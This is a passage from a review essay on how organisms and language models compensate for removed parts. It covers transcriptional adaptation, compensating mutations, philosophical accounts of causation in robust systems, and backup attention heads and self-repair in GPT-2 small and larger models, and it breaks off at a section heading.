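Two groups published the link to messenger RNA decay at the same time but disagreed about the proteins involved. *PTC-bearing mRNA elicits a genetic compensation response via Upf3a and COMPASS components* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) attributed the response to Upf3a, another protein connected with decay. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (2025) reports that losing UPF1 at least partly blocks the response in zebrafish, worms, and mouse and human cells, but says that what triggers the response is still debated.

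Decay happens outside the nucleus and transcription inside it, so something has to connect them. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, identified a candidate in ILF3, a protein that binds RNA and moves in and out of the nucleus. They disrupted genes across the genome in mouse cells that had a faulty *Actg1* gene and an added normal copy, so a lack of Actg1 protein could not cause the response. Losing ILF3 reduced the activity of the related gene *Actg2* in these cells but not in normal ones. The faulty RNA still decayed, so ILF3 probably acts after that step. The researchers could also activate related genes by introducing certain short RNA fragments or by bringing ILF3 to those genes' RNA.

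To see how common the response is, they compared two ways of disabling genes in human cells. Cutting a gene usually leaves a faulty messenger RNA, while CRISPR interference stops the cell from making the RNA. For 84 disabled genes, they found 754 cases in which another gene became at least 1.5 times as active after cutting and responded at least 1.5 times as strongly as it did to interference. Another 2,559 cases, which they used as a control group, showed a stronger response to interference. Because differences in that direction were so common, a difference between the methods is weak evidence of transcriptional adaptation in any one case. They confirmed five of the responses individually, and all five disappeared in cells without UPF1 or ILF3. They warned that the other cases would need testing too.

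The main recent evidence against a universal response comes from yeast. In *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026) studied 282 wild diploid strains and found 2,863 instances of a gene with one normal copy and one copy predicted to produce a shortened protein. The damaged copies contributed less messenger RNA than the normal ones, as expected if the cells were destroying the RNA from the damaged copies. But neither the normal copies nor related genes showed clear signs of compensating.

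This test covers many natural mutations, but it is not very sensitive. The damaged copies usually still accounted for close to half of the messenger RNA, so in many cases the RNA may not have decayed enough to trigger a response. In zebrafish, mutations that caused little decay also failed to activate other genes. The yeast result does show that a shortened protein does not generally provoke a strong response in this species. Marszałek and colleagues suggest that most of these mutations do too little harm for such a mechanism to evolve, and that yeast relies mainly on general network buffering.

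The response doesn't always increase the activity of related genes. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* reports that in one family of worm genes, some mutations made related genes more active and others made them less active. In plants, *Ribosome stalling-induced NIP5;1 mRNA decay triggers ARGONAUTE1-dependent transcription downregulation* links the decay of one messenger RNA to reduced transcription. The response may not have evolved to protect organisms from mutations, and finding it in a mutant isn't enough to explain why the mutant is healthy.

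### Compensation over many generations

A deletion strain can also recover by acquiring new mutations. Suppose it grows at a fraction w of the normal rate, and one cell in a million has a mutation elsewhere in the genome that restores normal growth. After n generations of the recovered cells, their ratio to the others has risen by a factor of

2^(n(1 − w))

The recovered cells become as common as the others when this factor reaches a million. That takes about 40 generations if the strain grows at half the normal rate, 100 if it grows at 80%, and 2,000 if it grows at 99%. A colony grown from a single cell has already been through about 25 generations, so a sick strain may soon become healthier if a laboratory keeps regrowing it.

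In 2014, Béla Szamecz and colleagues grew yeast strains that were sick because they lacked one gene. According to Tautz and colleagues, about two-thirds of the 180 strains reached nearly normal fitness through mutations elsewhere in the genome. But the recovered strains differed from the wild type, and they varied in how well they grew in other environments. In other yeast experiments, strains that had lost a highly connected gene evolved a wider range of phenotypes, and some became fitter than the original cells. Bacteria have also recovered from damage to basic metabolic genes by rewiring their networks.

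Szamecz's group started with strains that had a defect, so we cannot use the two-thirds figure to estimate how many strains without a phenotype have recovered from one. But their result shows that a strain that is healthy now may have been sick when it was made.

In 2013, Teng and colleagues reported that most of the strains they examined from the yeast deletion collection had a mutation in a second gene that affected how cells responded to nutrients or survived heat. Separately made strains lacking the same gene often had mutations in the same second gene, which suggests that losing the first gene favored cells with the second mutation. Random damage from making the strains would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But a mutation can also spread because it helps cells survive on a crowded plate, without compensating for the missing gene. To show that it compensates, an experimenter has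 to separate the two mutations and measure the effect of each.

In yeast, it is fairly easy to separate the effect of a deletion from that of a compensating mutation. If a recovered strain has one compensating mutation, far from the deletion or on a different chromosome, experimenters can cross the strain with the wild type and let the offspring form spores. Half of the spores that inherit the deletion should lack the compensating mutation, and their growth will show what the deletion does alone. Experimenters can also make new deletion strains from diploids that still have one working copy of the gene, then test them before new mutations have time to spread.

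### Hours, development and generations

An organism can also compensate for a missing gene as it develops, which is slower than the response to faulty RNA but faster than the spread of new mutations. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe resting mouse cells that start dividing again when an experimenter deletes *Rb1*, a gene that helps hold back cell division. Cells from mice that never had the gene stay at rest, partly because they make more p107, a related protein. Researchers can detect this kind of compensation by comparing a mouse that lacks a gene from conception with one that loses it later, in a single tissue or in mature cells. The comparison isn't perfect, because a gene missing from the whole body may affect a tissue through other organs.

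| Time scale | What compensates | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Genes activated by decaying RNA | Delete the promoter, so that the cell makes no RNA from the gene |
| Development | Changes in how cells or tissues form without the gene | Delete the gene after the tissue has formed |
| Generations | New mutations elsewhere in the genome | Make the deletion again in fresh cells, or separate the mutations by crossing |

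A language model can compensate for a missing component within a single pass through its layers, without further training.

Acute protein removal limits compensation on all three time scales. An experimenter adds a short tag to a protein so that a particular drug makes the cell destroy it, often within an hour or so. The gene and its messenger RNA remain intact, so no faulty RNA causes transcriptional adaptation. The cell has also developed with the protein, and new mutations have no time to spread. If cells fail soon after losing a protein but a strain without its gene grows well, the strain has probably compensated.

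With this method, the tag may weaken the protein before the drug arrives, and the little protein left after the drug acts may be enough for the cell. Cells can also respond quickly to the loss of the protein itself, so the experimenter has to measure the effect before that response develops. A cell that still looks normal an hour after losing a protein may be using what the protein had already made.

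## Whether a part can be a cause when removing it changes nothing

Mice without MyoD are born with normal-looking muscles. MyoD can turn other cells into muscle, and most people would say it helps cause muscle in a normal mouse. But many philosophers hold that a cause makes a difference to its effect, and geneticists assume this whenever they interpret a knockout. By that standard, MyoD doesn't seem to be a cause of muscle.

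### Causes that make a difference

The philosopher James Woodward developed the idea of difference-making into an account called interventionism. According to Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, X causes Y in some background condition if some possible intervention on X in that condition would change Y or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is an idealized manipulation of X that can affect Y only by changing X.

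Some knockouts don't meet this standard. The first Myf5 knockout also disturbed the gene next to it. Mutations that set off transcriptional adaptation are a subtler case. They intervene on the gene, but they aren't clean interventions on the protein because the faulty RNA has effects of its own.

A null result can depend on the background condition. In the device with the output C AND (A OR B), changing A has no effect on the output while B is working. If B is broken and C works, removing A stops the output. So A causes the output in one background and not in the other. Woodward calls a causal relation stable if it holds across many backgrounds. His example is Huntington's disease. People with more than forty repeats of a certain DNA sequence in one gene develop it almost regardless of their environment and their other genes. Most relations between genes and phenotypes are much less stable.

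This is consistent, but it doesn't settle the question about MyoD, because in a normal mouse the other muscle genes are intact.

### Modularity

Interventionists usually add a condition called modularity, which means that it is possible to alter one causal relation in a system without altering the others. Boone illustrates it with a mousetrap. The starting position of the hammer depends on the catch and the holding bar, and the force with which it lands depends on its starting position and the strength of the spring. In the simplest form,

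hammer = a × catch + b × bar

force = c × hammer + d × spring

If someone pulls the hammer back by hand, the first equation no longer holds, but the second still does. The trap is modular in this respect. If moving the hammer also changed d, an experimenter couldn't separate the effect of the hammer's position from that of the spring.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

force = ac × catch + bc × bar + d × spring

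As long as nobody touches the hammer, this equation predicts the same force as the original pair. But it has no term for the hammer, so we can't use it to predict what happens when someone moves the hammer by hand. For an interventionist, the two descriptions are different causal claims, even though they are algebraically equivalent.

In genetics, modularity means that after a knockout the remaining genes affect the organism by the same rules as before, so geneticists can attribute any change to the missing gene. The device meets this condition, because the same rule connects B and C to the output whether or not A is there.

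### Mitchell's argument

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argued in a 2008 article and in her 2009 book *Unsimple Truths* that many biological systems are not modular. Lewens, in *How stripy are tigers?*, a review of the book, describes her broader complaint that philosophers of science take too many of their examples from physics. Boone reconstructs her argument about knockouts, which goes roughly like this:

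1. Geneticists work out what a gene does by knocking it out and seeing what changes.
2. In up to 30% of knockouts, little or nothing visible changes.
3. Some of these null results persist when researchers have removed every redundant copy of the gene. The best explanation is that the genetic network has reorganized itself.
4. When a network reorganizes, some of its other genes interact differently from before.
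5. The knockout has therefore altered causal relations besides the one it targeted, so the system is not modular.
6. Standard methods of causal inference assume modularity, so biology needs other methods and a different account of causation.

Mitchell thought that systems with complex feedback, including these gene networks, still have "true component causes", and that interventionism fails to describe them.

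The figure in the second premise is uncertain. Boone cites another estimate of 10–15% and doubts that anyone can know the number yet, because researchers keep finding new phenotypes. The German Mouse Clinic, which tests mutant mice by standard protocols, examined more than 80 knockout lines and found previously unknown phenotypes in 95% of them. Mice lacking a receptor called MC5-R seemed normal in growth, behavior, fat, muscle, reproduction and stress hormones until researchers made them swim for three minutes in an unrelated test and noticed that they stayed wet longer. Their coats held nearly twice as much water as normal because certain glands were not working properly, and the mice had serious trouble regulating their temperature.

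Boone concludes that researchers should keep assuming modularity when they see a null result, because the assumption leads them to look for the missing phenotype. That is good advice about what to do next, but it doesn't show that the phenotype exists.

The third premise probably applies to only a minority of null results, judging by the yeast metabolism model of Papp and colleagues. Still, one real case would show that modularity can fail, so it matters more whether reorganization violates modularity, as the step from 4 to 5 assumes.

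### Boone's reply

Redundancy is not much of a problem for modularity. If a spare copy takes over from a deleted gene, it does the same job by the same rules, and researchers can find it by deleting both. Mitchell's argument depends instead on reorganization. Boone replies that reorganization often results from feedback, in which the knockout changes the other relations through a chain of causes that researchers can trace.

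A spider that has just lost a leg walks badly because its nervous system is still controlling eight legs. It recovers as it adjusts the movements of the other seven. An experimenter who watches right after the loss can see what the leg contributed, and by continuing to watch can see how the spider compensates.

Boone's main example is a 2005 study by Swensen and Bean of Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire in bursts. Sodium flowing into the cell is the main current that sustains a burst. Swensen and Bean reduced it in two ways, and the bursts continued in both cases:

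| Intervention | How the cell kept firing |
|---|---|
| A toxin that blocks sodium channels within moments | The electrical spikes changed shape, which reduced the outward flow of potassium by about half |
| Knockout of the gene for one type of sodium channel | More calcium flowed in, and that calcium triggered less outward potassium current than it normally would |

The toxin worked too quickly for the cell to make new channels. To find out what was compensating, the researchers recorded the cell's voltage while it fired, then forced the cell through the same voltage changes and measured the currents. Looking early would not have avoided the compensation, because it happened within the burst itself.

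Boone takes such cases to show that robust systems often violate acyclicity rather than modularity. A causal structure is acyclic if no chain of causes leads back to its starting point. A room with a thermostat is cyclic, because the temperature and the heater control each other. Many statistical methods for discovering causes assume acyclicity, so Boone agrees with Mitchell that robustness makes causal inference harder. But he thinks researchers can still assume modularity when they intervene on such systems to study them, if they pay attention to time scale.

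The toxin experiment supports him. Less potassium flowed out, but a given potassium current had the same effect on the burst as before, so a quantity had changed and the rule had not. The knockout is a harder case because the link between calcium and potassium was weaker, which is a change in a rule. Woodward's definition of modularity, as Boone quotes it, requires an intervention to leave the other equations in the system unchanged. Boone answers that the weaker link was probably an effect of the knockout. If so, the experiment is still informative, but only under a looser requirement than Woodward's definition. Mitchell's claim therefore holds when equations that describe the normal cell are applied to a mouse that grew up without the gene.

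Researchers could repair the equations by adding a variable for the strength of the link and an equation for how the cell adjusts it. They could probably repair most failures of modularity this way, but only after finding the mechanism, which a geneticist with an unexplained null result hasn't yet done.

Compensation can also occur without a loop. Suppose MyoD promotes muscle directly and also represses Myf5, which promotes muscle too. Deleting MyoD removes its direct effect but lifts the repression of Myf5, and neither path leads back to MyoD. A knockout can therefore give a null result even in a modular, acyclic system.

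This case violates a different assumption, causal faithfulness, which Boone (2019) explains in *Functional Robustness* as the assumption that two causally related variables are also statistically dependent. It would fail if, for example, eating fish raised the risk of dementia through mercury by exactly as much as it lowered the risk through omega-3 fats. People who ate more fish would then have the same risk as everyone else, although fish affected the risk in two ways. Regulation that keeps an outcome steady in an organism produces such exact matches, so faithfulness can't be defended there in the usual way, by arguing that they would be extraordinary coincidences.

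The balance usually holds only within limits. Purkinje cells keep firing in bursts until they have lost about half of their sodium current, so a larger reduction shows that the bursting depends on that current. A geneticist who has already deleted a gene can't reduce it further and has to disturb something else as well.

### Changing the resolution of the model

In *Causation and counterfactual dependence in robust biological systems*, Strand and Oftedal (2013) accept that causal claims are relative to a model, meaning a chosen set of variables and the relations between them. They suggest describing the system in either less or more detail when a gene seems to make no difference.

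A less detailed description handles redundancy well. In the device, we can replace A and B with a single variable V, which is on if at least one of them works. The output is then C AND V, and turning off V stops it. Strand and Oftedal apply this to two worm genes, *glh-1* and *glh-4*. Knocking down either one alone had no detectable effect on the worms' egg cells, but knocking down both made 97% of the worms sterile. So whether at least one of the two genes works makes a clear difference to fertility. In an earlier paper, *Functional Stability and Systems Level Causation*, they used knockouts without an effect to argue that causes can exist at a higher level than single genes.

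Once we merge A and B into one variable, we can no longer ask about A alone. The merged variable behaves the same way whether both genes normally contribute or B is inactive until A is lost. We also have to know which genes to merge, and we usually have to do a double knockout first to find that out.

A more detailed description suits cases in which the whole network adjusts to the loss of a part. In a computer model of *E. coli* metabolism, blocking 48 reactions one at a time stopped growth in only seven cases and reduced it by less than 5% in 32 others. One of the blocked reactions was the first in the pentose phosphate pathway, which normally makes about two-thirds of the cell's NADPH. When this reaction was blocked, the cell made a related molecule, NADH, by another route and converted it into NADPH, and growth was almost normal.

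Strand and Oftedal propose checking the normal route one step at a time. Changing the first enzyme changes the amount of the next substance, which changes the one after it, and so on until NADPH. If every step holds, the enzyme is a cause of NADPH production, even though removing it barely changes the total. They add two safeguards. First, the changes at each step must be ones that the previous step can bring about. Otherwise the method could count something as a cause when it isn't one. In an example of Woodward's, a dog bites a man's right hand, so he presses a button with his left hand, and a bomb explodes. The bite affects how he presses the button, and pressing it sets off the bomb, but the bite does not cause the explosion. Second, each step must be tested in a system that has been normal until that moment, so that an earlier change has not already triggered the compensation.

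This gives a sensible answer about the enzyme, but it requires a known pathway. If a gene's function is unknown and knocking it out has no detectable effect, there may be no steps to check.

Strand and Oftedal also define a narrower kind of cause, which must make a difference while the variables off its own path stay at their normal values. If B is normally inactive, we hold it inactive and remove A. The output stops, so A is a cause and B is not. If A and B are both normally active, however, neither counts as a cause on its own, because each can produce the output without the other. The definition therefore works for a dormant backup but gives an odd result for ordinary redundancy.

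Some philosophers don't want causal claims to depend so heavily on the choice of model. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow offers a theory in which removing an inessential variable from a model never changes whether one thing caused another.

### Measuring contribution and dependence separately

A part can also be unnecessary because it never did anything. Ay and Krakauer (2007), in *Geometric robustness theory and biological networks*, define robustness as how much a part contributed before its removal minus how much the system's behavior changes afterward. A system therefore doesn't count as robust merely because it survives losing an idle part.

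Let T(o | a, b) be the probability of output o when A is in state a and B is in state b. The contribution of A is

Σ p(a, b) T(o | a, b) log [ T(o | a, b) / Σ_a′ p(a′) T(o | a′, b) ]

The first sum runs over all states and outputs. The expression measures how far the real output differs from what we would get if we kept B in its actual state and chose A's state at random, in its usual proportions. Ay and Krakauer call the change after removal exclusion dependence. Its formula is the same, but with p(a′ | b) in place of p(a′). With this substitution, the system may use whatever can be inferred about A from B's state, so B can stand in for A if the two usually vary together.

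The values for the device, with C always working and logarithms to base 2, are:

| How A and B behave | Contribution of A | Exclusion dependence | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is on half the time, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are on half the time and both off the other half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A is not connected to the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, A makes a difference only when B is off, which is half the time. In the second row, B always matches A, so B still carries everything A did after A is removed. A single knockout would look harmless in the second and third rows, but the measure of contribution differs between them.

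Ay and Krakauer also considered a system with N identical copies of a part, in which the output follows one copy chosen at random. If each copy has an even chance of surviving, the exclusion dependence is 0.5^N bits, which is 0.5 for one copy, 0.25 for two and about 0.06 for four. But each copy also contributes less as N grows, which partly explains a null result from removing one of many copies.

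These measures are hard to apply to a knockout. A part that never varies has a contribution of zero, however much the system uses it, so A would score zero in a device where A and B were always on. Many genes that a cell uses all the time vary little, and an experimenter would have to vary them artificially. Exclusion dependence also assumes that the system adapts to the loss as well as possible. Like flux balance analysis, it therefore gives a best case, and a real cell may lose much more, especially just after the removal.

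### Three questions about one null result

A null result raises three questions that are easy to confuse, and each needs a different experiment. Removing the part and letting the system respond shows whether the part is needed. Removing it while holding the other parts in their normal state, or tracing its influence step by step, shows whether it contributes in the intact system. Breaking another part and then removing this one shows whether it could contribute if something else failed.

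| Part of the device | Does removing it stop the output? | Does it do so if the other parts stay in their normal state? | Does it do so if another part has already failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, when B is also active | No | No | Yes |
| A, when B is normally dormant | No | Yes | Yes |
| B, when it is normally dormant | No | No | Yes |
| A, when it is not connected | No | No | No |

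A single knockout fills in only the first column, and a double knockout adds the third. Neither fills in the second.

In the second row, A is working in the intact device, but holding B in its normal state doesn't reveal this. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) distinguishes dependence, whether the effect would change if the cause had been different, from production, whether the cause transmits its influence through intermediate steps. The output in the second row does not depend on A, but A may still help produce it. To find out, an experimenter would have to follow A's influence toward the output.

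The same questions have different answers for MyoD. Muscles look normal at birth without it, but they need it for repair after injury. The double knockout suggests that it could also contribute if Myf5 failed.

It is less certain whether MyoD contributes in a normal embryo. Myf5 becomes much less active once MyoD turns on, which suggests that MyoD does much of the later work. Merging the genes into one variable would hide this. On Mitchell's account, Myf5 has taken on a different role in the mutant. But if MyoD represses Myf5, then Myf5 follows the same rule in both animals and is more active in the mutant because its repressor is gone. The missing experiment, deleting MyoD while holding Myf5 at its normal level, would help. If muscle failed to form, MyoD would be a cause of muscle in normal mice despite the null result. If muscle still formed, the normal amount of Myf5, perhaps with help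 from Mrf4, would be enough, and researchers would have to trace what MyoD does in the embryo to learn whether it contributes.

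## Language models that compensate for removed components

Researchers who remove attention heads from a language model often see little change, much as geneticists do when they delete yeast genes. In 2019 Michel and colleagues showed that they could ablate individual heads without losing much performance. That year Voita and colleagues published a paper subtitled "Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can Be Pruned". Pruning means permanently removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. An engineer can prune a head without knowing why the model works without it, but a researcher studying what the head does has to interpret the null result, as a geneticist does.

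Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest that compensation may help explain the pruning results. They study self-repair, in which ablating one component changes the output of later components in a way that makes up for the loss. The later components do the same calculation as before, but on a different input.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the first known case of this compensation in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The usual score for this task is the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heads in earlier layers pass on the information that "John" has appeared twice. Three later heads, the name movers, then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

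When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the model could still do the task, because other heads that had contributed little now raised the logit of "Mary". They identified eight of these heads and called them backup name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by setting the three name movers' outputs to zero. They then measured each head's direct contribution to the margin, excluding any effect its output has through later components.

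| Part of the model | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers had contributed 2.52 to the margin, yet removing them lowered it by only 0.28. By Gong and colleagues' figures, the backups gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.17, so about half of the compensation came from heads that nobody had labeled as backups, although the paper attributes the recovery to the backups. The heads' contributions don't add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also affect it.

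### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on a task that requires factual knowledge. A typical prompt was "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They measured the importance of each attention layer (all the heads at one depth in the network) in two ways. They calculated how much the layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's preferred answer. They also replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how far that logit fell.

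For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would, even though ablation may also disrupt later layers that use the output. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated every layer's direct contribution after each ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, although they concede that sometimes only one other head becomes more important.

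Removing the attention layer also affected the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each position in the text separately. Some of these had been lowering the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less after the removal.

A network can learn to compensate for removed components without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to manage without them. Dropout would be an obvious explanation for backups, but this model has them and was trained without it.

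### Repair is partial and varies from word to word

Both experiments used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

self-repair = change in the logit of the correct next token − change in the head's direct effect

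Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the head's direct contribution.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. On average it was incomplete, so ablating a head still did some harm. Even for the same head, it varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model hardly compensated, and on others it overcompensated, predicting the correct token more strongly without the head than with it. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing them.

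Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair is encouraging for researchers who only want to know which heads matter for a task. A few heads are usually far more important than the rest, so they would still stand out if the model compensated for half of their effect. The problem is more serious for heads of moderate importance, and for tasks like the one with Mary and John, in which the model compensates for nearly all of the loss.

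### Rescaling

Some of the repair comes from layer normalization, which divides the running total by a number proportional to its length before the model computes its logits. If a head strongly predicts the correct token, other components usually do too, so the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the total. Removing the head then shortens the total, and the model divides what is left by a smaller number, which gives every remaining contribution a larger effect on the logits.

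For a head in the last layer, the only effects on the logit are the loss of the head's contribution and this rescaling:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head directly adds 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, but the rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

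Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. No other head or neuron takes over the lost job during rescaling, which is more like a side effect of the arithmetic than the purposeful self-repair they had first assumed. Other apparent repair may also be a side effect, because an ablation can put a network into a state that no real text would produce.

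Rescaling explains little of the result for Mary and John. The formula applies to a margin as well as to a single logit, and 2% of a margin of 2.57 is 0.05. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the scale at its normal value, the importance of the backup heads still grew by about 80% as much as it did when the scale could change.

### Heads that suppress less

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain another part of the repair. They studied L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 small that mostly lowers logits. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components tend to predict "love" again, because words often recur. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes the correct "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything L10H7 does except this behavior, about 77% of its effect on the model's predictions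 remained.

L10H7 also works against the right answer in the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared in the text, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not enough to change the model's answer. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so L10H7 suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to L10H7 and one similar head. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the combined contribution of the 133 other heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39.

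Single neurons in the MLP layers can also compensate for an ablated head. If a head raises a logit by 1, and this causes a later neuron to lower it by 0.7, then ablating the head also removes the neuron's effect, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons did much of this repair on any given token, but the neurons differed between tokens. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

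Calling this repair is a little misleading. The head in the example contributed only 0.3 overall in the intact model, because it also triggered a response that canceled most of what it added. The ablation measures this net contribution correctly. The loss looks surprisingly small only when compared with the head's direct effect, which excludes the response. When a backup head takes over, however, the ablation understates the ablated head's contribution in the intact model.

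Backup heads and suppressing heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways:

| Type of head | While the name movers predict "Mary" | What the head does when it attends to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit |

Removing the name movers reverses both responses, and both reversals favor the prediction "Mary". It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly encodes the predicted name, and this made little difference to most of the backups. Some other part of the output must suppress the backups, but nobody has fully identified it.

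### Why a model has backups

A network trained without dropout never loses a component during training, so training can't favor heads that compensate for a missing one. Biologists have a similar puzzle about why evolution keeps a perfect backup for a gene. One answer is that the backup has another function, and this seems true of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads move names in ordinary text, although they add little in the sentences about Mary and John.

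They also fed the backup heads the running total that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names, so both kinds of head apparently respond to the same cue. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the running total serves as a draft of the answer and each layer tends to reduce its remaining errors. On this view, earlier components leave a signal that the sentence needs a name. The first head able to supply one does so, and probably also adds a signal that the name has been supplied. If that head is missing, the first signal is still there and a later head responds to it, without any component having to detect the damage.

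Rushing and Nanda found some support for this idea. Some heads contribute less when a researcher adds the heads' own output to their input, as one would expect if that output shows that the job is already done. But other heads contribute more in the same test. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that some basic kinds of head, such as those that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word, have no backup.

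### Why single ablations miss a backup

A researcher who ablated the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time would underestimate both the name movers and their backups. Gong and colleagues compared the separate effects of ablating these heads with the effect of ablating them together:

| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate drops in margin | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
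| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven components did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects. Geneticists would call this a negative interaction if it occurred between two yeast genes. It falls well short of synthetic lethality, since the margin was still about 1.27 and the model still scored the right name higher on 71% of the prompts.

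Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of the intact model can fail to separate a backup from a part that does nothing. Their proof uses a small made-up model. Let q be 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if someone has removed them. Let b be the activity of a backup head, which is 1 unless someone ablates it, and let n be the activity of another head that is not connected to the output. The output is

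q + (1 − q) × b

In the intact model, q = 1 and the output is 1 whatever b is. A researcher can measure three things about each head separately: how active it is, how much the output changes when someone ablates it, and how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in its activity. The heads b and n have an activity of 1, and both of the other measurements are 0 for each. Any score based on these three numbers must therefore give b and n the same value. They differ only once the primary heads are gone:

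| Heads ablated | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| n | 1 |
| Primary heads | 1 |
| Primary heads and n | 1 |
| Primary heads and b | 0 |

When q and b can only be 0 or 1, the formula is the "A or B" part of the device in the first section. It can also be written q + b − qb, and swapping q and b doesn't change it. So the three measurements can't show which heads are primary and which are the backup either. In a real network, a researcher would have to see which heads normally supply the output.

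The proof shows that such cases are possible, but real backups may not be this well hidden. It also covers only measurements of one head at a time, so comparing heads might still reveal the backup.

### Scoring heads by how much their importance grows

Gong and colleagues measure the size of the effect of ablating each head in the intact model. Then they remove the name movers and measure how much more the output changes when they ablate the head again. The head's score is the second size minus the first. A backup should score high because its effect grows when the name movers are gone. Heads that are idle or matter equally in both states score near zero.

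To measure the size of an effect, they look at how the logits of all possible next tokens change. If token i has probability p_i in the intact model and its logit changes by v_i, the size is

Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_i v_i

This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. It excludes any change that is equal for every token, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

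The method is related to the genetic interactions that geneticists measure with double mutants. If a researcher removes only one primary head, the change in a candidate backup head's effect is exactly the interaction between the two, on an additive scale. Gong and colleagues prove that when three primary heads are removed, the change is the sum of all the interactions linking the candidate to them: three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way. Their method measures this sum without calculating the seven terms separately. Scoring the 141 remaining heads this way takes 283 runs of the model over the prompts, whereas measuring all the pairwise interactions takes 567. The higher-order terms added little in this task, as the pairwise interactions alone ranked the backups almost as well.

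They judged each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | State of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best method for estimating a head's importance to the answer | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head | Without the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect of ablation | Both | 0.941 |

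The third method did worse than the fourth because it also gave high scores to heads that had been important all along. Even with the growth score, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups.

Two other measurements of the intact model nearly matched or beat the growth score. The first was how closely a head's activity varied with that of the name movers, which scored 0.93. The second was how strongly a head attended to the name "Mary" when the model was about to answer, which scored 0.96. These results don't contradict the proof, because the measurements compare a head with the name movers or rely on knowing what name movers do. But they show that the backups in GPT-2 small can be detected before anything fails. Similarly, a geneticist can find a paralogue from its sequence before deleting anything.

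Wang and colleagues derived the eight labels from experiments that removed the name movers, so a method that also removes them has an advantage. Gong and colleagues made a second list of five likely backups without removing anything, based on what heads attend to and copy. On this list, the growth score reached 0.983 and single ablations reached 0.444.

They also tested whether any damage to the model would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random groups of three heads, they chose the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in effect on the output. Removing these groups gave a result of about 0.40, worse than guessing, while removing a single name mover gave 0.94. The backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Their response is also gradual, since halving the name movers' output increased the backups' output by about half as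 much as removing the name movers did.

### Preventing the compensation

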